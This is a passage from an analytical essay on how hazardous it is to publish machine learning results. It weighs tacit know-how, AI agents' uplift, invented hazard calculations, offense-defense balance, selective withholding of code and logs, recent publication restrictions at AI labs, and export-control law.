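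These agents also work with OpenAI's own code and get their tasks from people who know what a good result looks like, help that an outsider's agents would not have. They can be expensive, too. Udinmwen reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) that the researchers who use them most run up bills of as much as $23,000 a day.

A small experiment suggests how fast AI help is improving. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gave people eight hours of working time to make a fine-tuning program run faster and randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as people with the older Opus 4.6 got in eight. This was a pilot with a single task, which was unusually easy to score because progress could be measured by timing the program.

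### Is execution becoming cheaper faster than ideas?

Whether AI systems can supply what a paper leaves out affects how dangerous the paper is. Suppose a team needs a year to find an idea and another year to implement it. A paper that describes the idea saves the first year. If AI agents cut implementation to a month, the paper reduces the total from 13 months to one. It still saves a year, but far more teams can commit to a month of work than to a year. If agents also cut the time to find the idea to a month, the paper saves only that month.

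Papers therefore become more hazardous if agents get better at carrying out ideas while remaining poor at finding them. The AI researchers interviewed for *Automation of AI R&D* (Owen, 2024) thought that engineering would be easier to automate than coming up with ideas. The two case studies with unpublished papers fit that prediction well, since the agents managed the engineering but failed at the research. OpenAI's success rates also point to rapid progress in carrying out ideas.

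The SDPO test fits less well, because the models that knew the technique did not match it, as they should have if execution had become easy. There is also no series of measurements for ideas comparable to OpenAI's figures for tasks. Owen and Bye think recent models did far better on their test than models from a year earlier would have, so progress on ideas may be fast too.

Carrying out a published method is probably getting easier more quickly for small experiments, where an agent can write the program and get the result within hours, than for large training runs. A paper about a small experiment now gives more people a usable method than it would have a few years ago. The evidence does not support the same conclusion for large runs.

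### Twenty attempts at a large model

Most tests of agents involve very little computing. In PostTrainBench, a public test, an agent has ten hours on one chip to improve a model of one to four billion parameters by any method. OpenRSI, a project with partners at several universities, is preparing much larger tasks, including one on pre-training. The table compares the chip-hours for one run of each test with those for two real models. The chips differ, so the comparison is rough.

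| Test or model | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| PostTrainBench | 10 |
| PaperBench | up to 12 |
| NanoGPT speedrun tasks | about 80 |
| SDPO test | 3,000 |
| OpenRSI's planned pre-training task | 18,432 |
| SmolLM3, main run | 276,480 |
| Olmo 3 32B, pre-training | about 980,000 |

Even OpenRSI's planned task is only a fifteenth of the size of SmolLM3's main run, and SmolLM3 is a small model by current standards.

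The difference matters because agents rely heavily on repeated attempts. In the speedrun tests, an agent could run up to 20 versions of its program, each for no more than an hour. Training the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 cost $2.75 million, so 20 full attempts would cost $55 million. A sensible agent would test its ideas on small models first, as human engineers do, but small tests can miss faults that appear only in the full run, as happened with SmolLM3.

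Slow feedback also makes it harder to work out what a paper leaves out. When a program crashes, an agent has something to work on within minutes. But the SmolLM3 team had trained on a trillion tokens before it found, by comparing its model with one of its earlier ones, that the new model was worse than it should have been. An agent with the published paper but no earlier model could not have made that comparison.

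Agents have therefore lowered the know-how barrier most for people reproducing small results. They can also help a team that has a large cluster by writing software, monitoring runs and suggesting causes of failures. Such a team would need fewer experienced engineers than Meta or BigScience did in 2022, though it would still need someone who could tell when the agent was wrong. A team without a cluster gains much less, because agents can't replace the missing chips.

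## How dangerous is a written result?

The danger of publishing a result depends on how many people might misuse it, how much the paper improves their chances, and how much harm each of them could do. One formula combines all three:

hazard = sum over types of actor of [ number × (chance of success with the paper − chance without it) × harm if successful ]

The uplift is the chance of success with the paper minus the chance without it. Both are chances of succeeding by a deadline, which is two years in the example below. The formula also covers people who try only because the paper inspired them, since their chance without it is zero. The short item in *New Scientist* inspired several British laser projects in this way.

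### Two papers and 525 actors

Suppose two papers are published. One is execution-limited, perhaps a description of a very large training run, and the other is idea-limited, perhaps a trick that works on any downloaded model. Suppose also that 5 rival laboratories, 20 well-funded newcomers and 500 small groups would misuse either result if they could reproduce it, and that every success does the same harm. All the numbers are invented.

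| Actors | Execution-limited paper: chance without → with | Extra successes | Idea-limited paper: chance without → with | Extra successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 rival laboratories | 0.90 → 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.60 → 1.00 | 2 |
| 20 funded newcomers | 0.25 → 0.40 | 3 | 0.20 → 0.90 | 14 |
| 500 small groups | 0 → 0 | 0 | 0.05 → 0.80 | 375 |
| Total | | 3.25 | | 391 |

The idea-limited paper is about 120 times as hazardous as the execution-limited paper, almost entirely because small groups can use it. Most of the execution-limited paper's hazard comes from the newcomers. The laboratories gain little from it because they would probably have succeeded anyway, and the small groups gain nothing because they cannot carry out the work.

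Suppose that AI agents take over some of the engineering, so that a newcomer's chance of success becomes 0.35 without the execution-limited paper and 0.70 with it. The newcomers' extra successes rise from 3 to 7 and the total from 3.25 to 7.25, which makes the same text more than twice as hazardous.

The result depends heavily on small groups' chance of success being zero. If the execution-limited paper raised that chance by one percentage point, it would add five successes, more than all the other groups combined. A chance of zero is also hard to confirm. An experimenter would have to see about 300 groups fail in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate was below 1%.

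Lewis, Millett and colleagues (2018) argue in *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* that the risk of publishing an easy discovery depends on how many likely misusers there are and how sophisticated they are. If they are few and sophisticated, sharing it may be safe because they probably know it already. Publishing can be risky when there are many unsophisticated misusers, since many of them would never have made the discovery themselves.

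Researchers can sometimes measure both chances directly. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who could use AI models with novices with only ordinary internet access, on computer-based biology problems. The models raised accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a randomised trial in a physical laboratory, where both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. The paper suggests that demonstrations may be better than text for teaching skills such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, which is what Collins called ostensive knowledge. Both studies measured help from AI models rather than from papers, but a similar trial could give a machine learning paper to half the participants. Owen and Bye's SDPO test, which used AI agents instead of people,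 is the closest equivalent so far.

### When some successes do more harm

A large organisation can usually do more with a result than a small one. Suppose a success does 100 units of harm if it is a laboratory's, 10 if it is a newcomer's and 1 if it is a small group's. The totals become:

execution-limited: 0.25 × 100 + 3 × 10 + 0 × 1 = 55

idea-limited: 2 × 100 + 14 × 10 + 375 × 1 = 715

The idea-limited paper is now only 13 times as hazardous as the other. No set of weights could reverse the order, because in this example the idea-limited paper gives every type of actor more uplift.

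But two papers may differ in how dangerous the things they describe are. One person using a method for training a frontier model might do more harm than hundreds using a prompting trick. With the original figures, the execution-limited paper is more hazardous if each success with it does over 120 times as much harm as a success with the other paper. Once agents are helping the newcomers, that threshold falls to 54 times.

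*Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* discusses technologies that let one person do as much damage as an army, and warns that a world in which many individuals have them "is not a world likely to endure". In that case the weights are nearly equal, so the sum depends mostly on the number of people.

The number of steps in a task also affects which actors matter most. *Who Should We Fear More* presents a model of biological misuse in which an actor has to complete several steps. Weak actors greatly outnumber powerful ones, but if there are many steps, the culprit is still likely to be powerful. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the likelier source. A simpler calculation shows why. Suppose each of 5 laboratories has a 90% chance of completing any one step, and each of 500 small groups has a 30% chance:

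| Steps | Expected successes, 5 laboratories | Expected successes, 500 small groups |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 × 0.9⁶ ≈ 2.7 | 500 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 0.4 |
| 2 | 5 × 0.9² ≈ 4.1 | 500 × 0.3² = 45 |

Public training software, AI agents and the release of good pre-trained models all remove steps from building a model, so they can change which actors a paper helps most.

The formula also assumes that ten successes do ten times as much harm as one. Sometimes the first success does nearly all the harm, for instance if the first developer to finish lets everyone download the model. With the execution-limited result, each of the five laboratories has a 90% chance of success even without the paper. If their chances are independent, the probability that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. Somebody will almost certainly succeed with or without the paper, so publishing it can only change when that happens.

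### Counting months

A second version of the formula measures time:

hazard = sum over types of actor of [ number × months gained × harm per month ]

Comparing the chance of having succeeded by each of several dates shows how many months are gained. The figures below are invented and describe one newcomer with the execution-limited paper.

| By the end of year | Without the paper | With the paper | Difference |
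|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.05 |

If each difference lasts a year, they add up to 0.4 years, so the average newcomer has the result nearly five months earlier. Twenty newcomers gain about eight years between them. Someone who looked only at the end of the fourth year would see a difference of five percentage points and miss most of the effect.

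The Soviet atomic bomb shows how much the choice of version can matter. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* cites the historian David Holloway, who judged that the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without any intelligence from the West. It tested one in August 1949. The stolen information made no difference to the chance of having a bomb by 1955, but it may have saved two or three years. Those years probably mattered. Stalin refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South in 1948 but agreed in 1950, partly because he thought the Soviet bomb would deter the Americans.

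Holloway's estimate seems to be an informed guess. Another historian, Michael Gordin, doubts that the Soviet Union saved any time, because its scientists checked the stolen data so laboriously. He accepts that they "surely saved much uncertainty", and a government may act more boldly when it is confident it will soon have a weapon. The spies passed on about 10,000 pages of technical material, far more than any paper contains.

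### Attackers and defenders

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, examine what determines whether a publication helps attackers more than defenders. The benefit to an attacker depends mainly on whether it would have had the knowledge anyway, from its own research or from other attackers, and on whether it can absorb and apply the research. The second factor depends on whether the attacker reads and understands the paper and on how much it needs beyond the paper.

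These factors work against each other, because the actors best able to use a paper are also the likeliest to have made the discovery themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe conclude that those in between benefit most, in a "Goldilocks zone" of capability. A small model gives the same result. Let i be the chance that an actor gets the idea without the paper, and e the chance that it can carry the idea out. It succeeds with probability i × e without the paper and e with it, so

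uplift = e − i × e = (1 − i) × e

| Actor (invented figures) | i | e | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival laboratory | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.095 |
| Funded newcomer | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Small group | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.019 |

If AI agents raise the small group's e from 0.02 to 0.20, its uplift also rises tenfold, to 0.19, and the zone widens to include weaker actors.

Researchers often argue that a paper does no harm because someone else will soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers deciding whether to publish should ignore this argument and ask what decision they would want the whole field to make. Otherwise, two laboratories with the same dangerous result could each assume the other will publish, conclude that its own paper adds no harm, and publish. A rival's plans are still relevant to predicting the effect of one more paper.

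Defenders may benefit from the paper too. How much depends on whether they already knew about the danger, how many more people will start working on a remedy, whether a remedy exists, and how much it costs to put in place. In the example, the execution-limited paper raises the expected number of successes from 9.5 to 12.75. It would do no net harm if it also let defenders prevent a quarter of the total damage from these successes. The idea-limited paper raises the number from 32 to 423, so defenders would have to prevent 92%.

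Software companies can sometimes come close to that, because they can send a correction to every user within weeks. Other weaknesses are much harder to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole lock system. Many misuses of AI exploit ordinary social habits. Shevlane and Dafoe mention criminals who imitated a chief executive's voice on the phone. People cannot easily stop recognising each other by voice, and a system to detect fakes might have to monitor everyone's calls.

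They tentatively conclude that publishing AI research will reduce security in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing software flaws does. This conclusion covers only deliberate misuse and leaves out the general benefits of science. Secrecy can also hamper defenders. Lewis and colleagues describe how, in 2013, researchers discovered what seemed to be a new botulinum toxin that no existing antitoxin could neutralise. The discoverers withheld its genetic sequence, which limited how many groups could look for a treatment. When other laboratories later received samples, they found that existing antitoxins did work.

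### Are papers safe because the know-how is tacit?

One argument for publishing freely starts from the difficulty of reproducing results. It has a counterpart in biology, where *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity* lists as a "myth" the idea that amateur biology could supply terrorists with useful knowledge and equipment. Applied to machine learning, the argument runs:

1. A paper leaves out know-how that its readers need.
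2. Readers who lack this know-how cannot soon get it.
3. The people who would misuse the result lack it.
4. Without it, the paper does not help them.

If all four statements are true, the uplift is zero and the paper is safe.

Papers on large training runs leave out necessary know-how, as the OPT and BLOOM notes show. But chain-of-thought prompting needed almost none, so the argument that missing know-how makes a paper less dangerous does not apply to results where the main obstacle was having the idea.

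Readers may soon be able to get the know-how that a paper leaves out. Most of what the OPT and BLOOM teams had to discover could have been written down but had not been, and much of it is now in public handbooks and software. The original developer cannot prevent this by staying silent. Cottier's *Drivers of large language model diffusion* describes a "diffusion cascade", in which each developer that catches up publishes something that helps the next. OpenAI never released the software that trained GPT-3, so NVIDIA's engineers solved the same problems themselves and published their code. Developers then used it to train at least five other large models.

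A supporter of the argument could reply that a delay of two or three years is still worth having, and that the best models will have improved by the time the barrier is gone. This reply is good if the danger comes from having a better model than everyone else, but weak if it comes from a fixed ability, such as imitating a particular person's voice. That ability will be just as harmful in three years unless defenders have used the time to prepare.

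Likely misusers differ in how much of the know-how they have. Lewis and colleagues point out that the same information can be harmless in the hands of a terrorist and dangerous in those of a hostile state. Small groups today have little experience of large training runs. Rival laboratories have plenty, and a government may be able to hire or compel people with that experience.

The claim that a paper is useless without the know-how is probably the weakest of the four, because an incomplete account can still save readers a lot of searching. Five days after the bombing of Hiroshima, the United States published the Smyth Report, an official history of its bomb project. The report deliberately left out many technical details, but Gordin found that Soviet engineers used it as a textbook and as "a checklist of problems that needed to be solved". It showed them the scale of the effort and gave them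 hints about which methods would work. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, thought that only the advanced technical secrets mattered. His critics thought the general outline would save the Soviet Union time, and Gordin considers them more right than wrong.

Lewis and colleagues warn that information may also be particularly hazardous to publish when it makes up for something the reader lacks. For example, a paper that halves the compute needed for a model is most valuable to groups that are short of chips. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) gives this as one reason governments and developers may need to restrict the publication of some algorithms.

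A fair reply to the point about searching is that a group lacking six things it needs still cannot succeed after getting one of them from a paper, so for now its uplift is zero. Lewis and colleagues agree that a piece of information is less hazardous when many other necessary pieces are missing. But the group keeps what it learned. If software or AI agents later supply the other five things, the paper becomes hazardous long after its authors judged it safe, and by then nobody can withdraw it. Lewis and colleagues therefore recommend considering a publication's likely future hazard as well as its present one.

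### Skilled readers may gain the most

A paper is more useful to people who already have the know-how, so the two are what economists call complements. The argument also overlooks this, because it treats know-how as a barrier that protects everyone from the paper.

In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) developed this idea for companies. A company's absorptive capacity is its ability to recognise the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it commercially, which they argue depends mainly on what the company already knows. They cite an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did. A company gains this capacity mostly by doing its own research, and needs more of it when the outside knowledge is less fully written down.

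Cohen and Levinthal could not observe absorptive capacity directly, so they tested one of its consequences. If companies do research partly to learn from others, they should spend more on it where useful outside knowledge is plentiful but hard to absorb. They used data from the 1970s and early 1980s on 1,719 business units of American manufacturing companies. They assumed that basic science is harder for a company to use than applied science because it is less aimed at the company's problems. As they predicted, research spending rose much more with the relevance of basic science to an industry than with the relevance of applied science. Companies were apparently willing to pay for the ability to learn, although the data do not show how much anyone gained from a particular paper.

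DeepMind and Google could use the news of GPT-3 because, as Rethink Priorities concluded, they mainly lacked the insight that such a model would be useful. A student who read the GPT-3 paper could do very little with it. If the main worry is a race between leading laboratories, tacit know-how offers almost no protection, because every laboratory in the race has it.

One reply is that skilled actors gain little because they would soon have made the discovery themselves. In the table above, the rival laboratory is the best at carrying out the idea but has less than a quarter of the newcomer's uplift because its i is 0.9. If the discovery were so unexpected that no laboratory would have made it within two years, i would be zero and the laboratory's uplift would be 0.95, the highest of the three. The Soviet physicists fall in between. Holloway thought they could use the stolen information well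 because they were already so advanced, yet it may still have saved them two or three years.

A second reply is that the leading laboratories do not need papers because they can hire each other's staff. Cohen and Levinthal, however, argue that new experts take time to become useful because they must learn how their employer works, and that a company needs competent people of its own to make use of them. This applies less to a laboratory that already trains large models than to a newcomer. Bostrom argues in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* that even a freely published idea takes time and effort to copy, so its inventor has a temporary lead.

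Cohen and Levinthal also describe "lockout", in which a company that stops investing in a fast-moving field may fail to recognise important discoveries, and catching up costs more the longer it waits. Lockout would make papers on the newest methods less useful to outsiders each year, even as older know-how becomes public. AI agents could weaken this effect, at least for small experiments, if they can explain and carry out methods that their users do not fully understand.

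## Which parts of a result are worth withholding?

A developer can publish some parts of a result and withhold others. These parts are the fact that it works, the idea behind it, the hyperparameters, the code and the training log. OpenAI published GPT-4's scores but almost nothing about its method, whereas Meta released OPT's paper, code and logbook together. Withholding different parts delays different people. The estimates below are rough and come from the cases in earlier sections.

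| Withheld layer | Who is delayed most | Likely cost to them |
|---|---|---|
| The fact that it works | Leading laboratories that could start at once | About six months for DeepMind and Google after GPT-3, by Cottier's guess |
| The idea | Anyone able to carry it out | The time to find it independently, at most four months for o1's method |
| Hyperparameters | Teams with chips but few spare runs | About 8% of the compute budget for a model like GPT-3 |
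| Code | Students, universities and new companies | Months of programming, and more failed attempts |
| Training log | Newcomers with a large cluster | Part of the six weeks OPT's engineers lost, or of BigScience's four-month rehearsal |

A company that wants to sell a product can hardly hide that the method behind it works. OpenAI revealed little more about o1 than that its method worked. This was probably still useful to rivals, though a student without chips could do almost nothing with it.

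An idea is easier to hide, but it will not stay hidden for long if it fits in a sentence that a departing employee can remember. Hyperparameters have become less worth hiding as more developers publish theirs, because a newcomer who cannot find one company's learning rate can start from another's. Unusual settings, such as the wider clipping range that the DAPO team had to work out for itself, are an exception.

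Withholding code does little to hinder leading laboratories, which have their own code, written for their own hardware. It hinders newcomers much more. Gundersen and colleagues had far more success reproducing results from papers that came with code. But withholding code works only until somebody else publishes a substitute, as NVIDIA did for GPT-3's training software.

### Why a logbook may help more than the paper

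Meta's engineers had the GPT-3 paper and still lost six weeks to false starts. They might have learned from an OpenAI log, but not from a longer paper about GPT-3's design, when to go back to an earlier checkpoint or what the loss scale looks like shortly before a run fails.

Papers seldom list failures, and a list of failures is valuable even without a solution. Suppose a run keeps diverging and eight remedies look equally promising. Only one works, and each takes a week to test. A team that tries them in random order needs on average

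(8 + 1) / 2 = 4.5 weeks

If a log records that four of the useless remedies failed, the average time to find the one that works falls to (4 + 1) / 2 = 2.5 weeks. If it also records which remedy worked, the team needs one week. BigScience published a list like this after its rehearsal. A log can also help readers judge how far to trust a reported failure. The OPT logbook, for example, shows that the team's test of SGD was faulty.

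However, logs go out of date. Much of the OPT logbook is about fp16 and one cluster, and it became less useful when other teams switched to bf16. Engineers also cannot predict the next run from a log, since even K2-Horizon models with the same recipe differed widely in stability. For an idea-limited result such as chain-of-thought prompting, a log would add nothing to the paper.

Nobody seems to have compared teams that had only a paper with teams that also had the log. For large training runs, though, the log and clean code probably help a newcomer more than the paper does, because the design is usually familiar and the hard part is keeping the run going. A leading laboratory has its own code and experience, so a paper with a new idea helps it more than the log and code do.

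### Why the debate is about papers

Debates about publication still concentrate on papers and finished models. Shevlane (2023), in *The artefacts of intelligence*, examined three attempts to control how AI researchers share their work, drawing on 42 interviews from 2019 to 2021. He took the term "knowledge-control regime" from Stephen Hilgartner, who had studied the Human Genome Project. It means a set of rules or customs that determines who may see, use or pass on a piece of knowledge, such as patents or military classification.

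AI researchers share their work mainly through conference publication and secondarily by releasing the software they write about, which is customary. Laboratories and universities look at publications when they hire and promote people, so a researcher who withholds a paper gives up a career advantage. Few logbooks are public, perhaps because researchers lose very little by withholding them.

Shevlane gives a strong reason for restraint that applies even if no single paper is dangerous. To a researcher, code is like a biologist's laboratory notebook because it lets others check the experiment, but strangers can also run it. He writes that AI systems leave the laboratory with a kind of "diplomatic immunity", because people treat them as scientific evidence rather than as potentially dangerous machines. If this continues, very capable systems could spread around the world without anyone deciding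 that they should.

The three attempts Shevlane studied were OpenAI's gradual release of GPT-2, the service that let people use GPT-3 without getting a copy, and new ethics requirements at conferences. In the first two, OpenAI restricted the trained model but published the paper. The third applied to papers, but authors often post their papers online while a conference is still considering them, so rejecting a paper does not keep it from readers. None of the three was aimed at training logs. Shevlane found that progress was slow and many researchers resisted. He mainly wanted to describe these attempts, and he left open who should govern AI research.

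### The case for releasing logs

Meta AI said it published the OPT logbook so that other researchers could build on the work and see how much compute and human effort it had taken. Developers who report a model's environmental impact usually leave out the experiments, which Meta says can take ten times the resources of the final run. A newcomer who reads a log can therefore budget more realistically, and may decide not to train a large model.

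Meta also argued that restricted access to large models was holding back research on bias, toxicity and robustness, because only organisations rich enough to have such a model could look for its faults and fix them. This is a good argument for giving researchers the model, but a weaker one for publishing the log. Someone studying toxic language needs to run the model, but can do that without knowing how often machines broke down during training.

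Meta gave its largest OPT model only to approved researchers, under a non-commercial licence intended partly to prevent misuse, while letting anyone read the logbook. That makes sense if the worry is people misusing OPT itself, but the logbook may have been the riskier release if a well-funded newcomer learning to build other large models is the greater concern.

BigScience's engineers wanted to share what Hugging Face calls the "hidden knowledge" of how to train large models, which got much less attention than the question of who could have the finished models. BigScience itself had a trial run fail for lack of such knowledge. Meta's logbook recorded similar trouble with fp16, but it came out two months after BLOOM's final run had begun, too late to prevent the failure.

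Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Outsiders found the mistakes about PPO and Chinchilla partly because OpenAI's code and the Chinchilla paper's source file were public. Many developers relied on both results. An outsider can't correct an error in a method that only one company can see, even if the company's safety claims depend on that method.

### DeepMind's delayed papers

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, which had spoken to seven current and former research scientists at Google DeepMind, reported that the company had made it harder for its researchers to publish. According to the story, excerpted in Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025), DeepMind had introduced stricter vetting and a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher, referring to the 2017 work behind modern language models, said "I cannot imagine us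 putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Some papers were never published, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*.

How much an embargo achieves depends on what rivals do in the meantime:

extra lead = the embargo, or the time rivals need to find the idea themselves, whichever is shorter

A six-month embargo delays rivals by six months only if they would need at least that long to find the idea themselves. If they would need four months, it delays them by four, and the last two months delay only people who could not have found the idea alone, such as most students and small companies. By Raschka's measure, open models were about three months behind closed ones in early December 2026. That figure covers overall ability, not individual methods, but it suggests that six months is a long time to expect a useful idea to stay secret.

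The head of Iris.ai, a European start-up, warned that DeepMind's research restrictions would stifle innovation (The Next Web, *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO*, 2025). According to a summary on joshuaberkowitz.us, DeepMind answered that telling researchers early what they could publish spared them wasted effort, and that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

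It is usually hard to tell whether a company is withholding something for safety or for profit, because a company afraid of a dangerous race would hide many of the same methods as one afraid of losing customers. Cases where the two motives would lead to different decisions are more informative. Sherwood News' *Google's DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* recounts that, according to former DeepMind researchers, the company held back work showing weaknesses in Google's own models and in OpenAI's. Such findings teach rivals little about building a model, and users and safety researchers would benefit from them. If the account is accurate, commercial interest explains those decisions better than safety does, though some weaknesses might be dangerous to publish before anyone has fixed them.

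### What Anthropic removed from METR's report

In autumn 2026 Anthropic let METR examine internal data to estimate how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI had probably caused most of the acceleration.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic removed it, saying that it "could accelerate other AI developers". Under the terms of the assessment, Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended on what was missing.

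This arrangement lets an independent group check a claim without revealing the details to competitors. It works best when any competent reader would draw the same conclusion from the evidence. Here, much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. Other readers might have disagreed with METR if they had been able to see that evidence.

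Some of what Anthropic left out of an earlier report would have been little use to a rival. In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just below 2 and the company thought the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. Publishing "about 2" would have given the public a more accurate picture without telling rivals anything more about how to achieve it. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

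Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee of Britain's House of Commons, asked Anthropic for the full report. Pip White, the company's head of UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. White (2026), in *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, said that the information was commercially sensitive and could speed up other developers, and accepted that withholding it made METR's work hard to verify. Byrne replied the same day that this reasoning added to concerns that AI companies were putting competition before public safety, and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. A parliamentary committee does not train models, so the main danger in giving it a copy is a leak.

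### Published and unpublished knowledge in export law

The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations cover technical information as well as goods. However, the section of the Code of Federal Regulations titled *Published* generally excludes unclassified technology and software once anyone can obtain them and pass them on freely. Putting them in a public library, presenting them at an open conference or posting them on a website is enough. An author may also send a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors or reviewers, provided the author intends to make it public if it is accepted.

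A companion section, *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023), also exempts the results of such research if the researchers intend to publish them. It does not exempt controlled technology that they receive for the research.

Unpublished information can fall under export rules even if it never leaves the country. COGR's handout *Overview of ITAR Regulations* (2001) quotes the Commerce Department's definition of "export" at the time, which includes releasing controlled technology to a foreign national. An engineer could therefore export know-how by explaining it to a foreign colleague. Whether the engineer needs a licence to do so depends on the technology, the recipient and the country.

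The evidence on tacit knowledge gives some support to the distinction between papers and personal help. Collins's laser builders and BLOOM's engineers depended on personal advice, and Raff rarely managed to reproduce a paper when its authors did not answer his questions. If readers often need personal help to reproduce a result, it makes sense to control that help and leave papers alone.

But the legal test is whether information is public, not how much it would help the recipient. Meta could post OPT's logbook for everyone, but the same notes might have come under the rules if Meta had sent them privately to one foreign laboratory with no plan to publish them. A published idea-limited result is also exempt, although its readers need no help to use it. When companies publish less, even for purely commercial reasons, more of their know-how comes under the rules.

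The regulations contain an exception that fits the evidence better. They still cover a file that has been posted online if someone can load it straight into a 3D printer or a computer-controlled machine tool to make a gun. (They also still cover some published encryption software.) The gun file is different because it leaves the user almost nothing to work out.

The nearest equivalent to such a file in machine learning is a finished model's weights, which are ready to run. A complete training program with its data and settings is closer to one than a paper is, but it needs a training cluster, which costs far more than a 3D printer. Developers also use the same training code for harmless models, so a similar exception for code would restrict a great deal of ordinary research.
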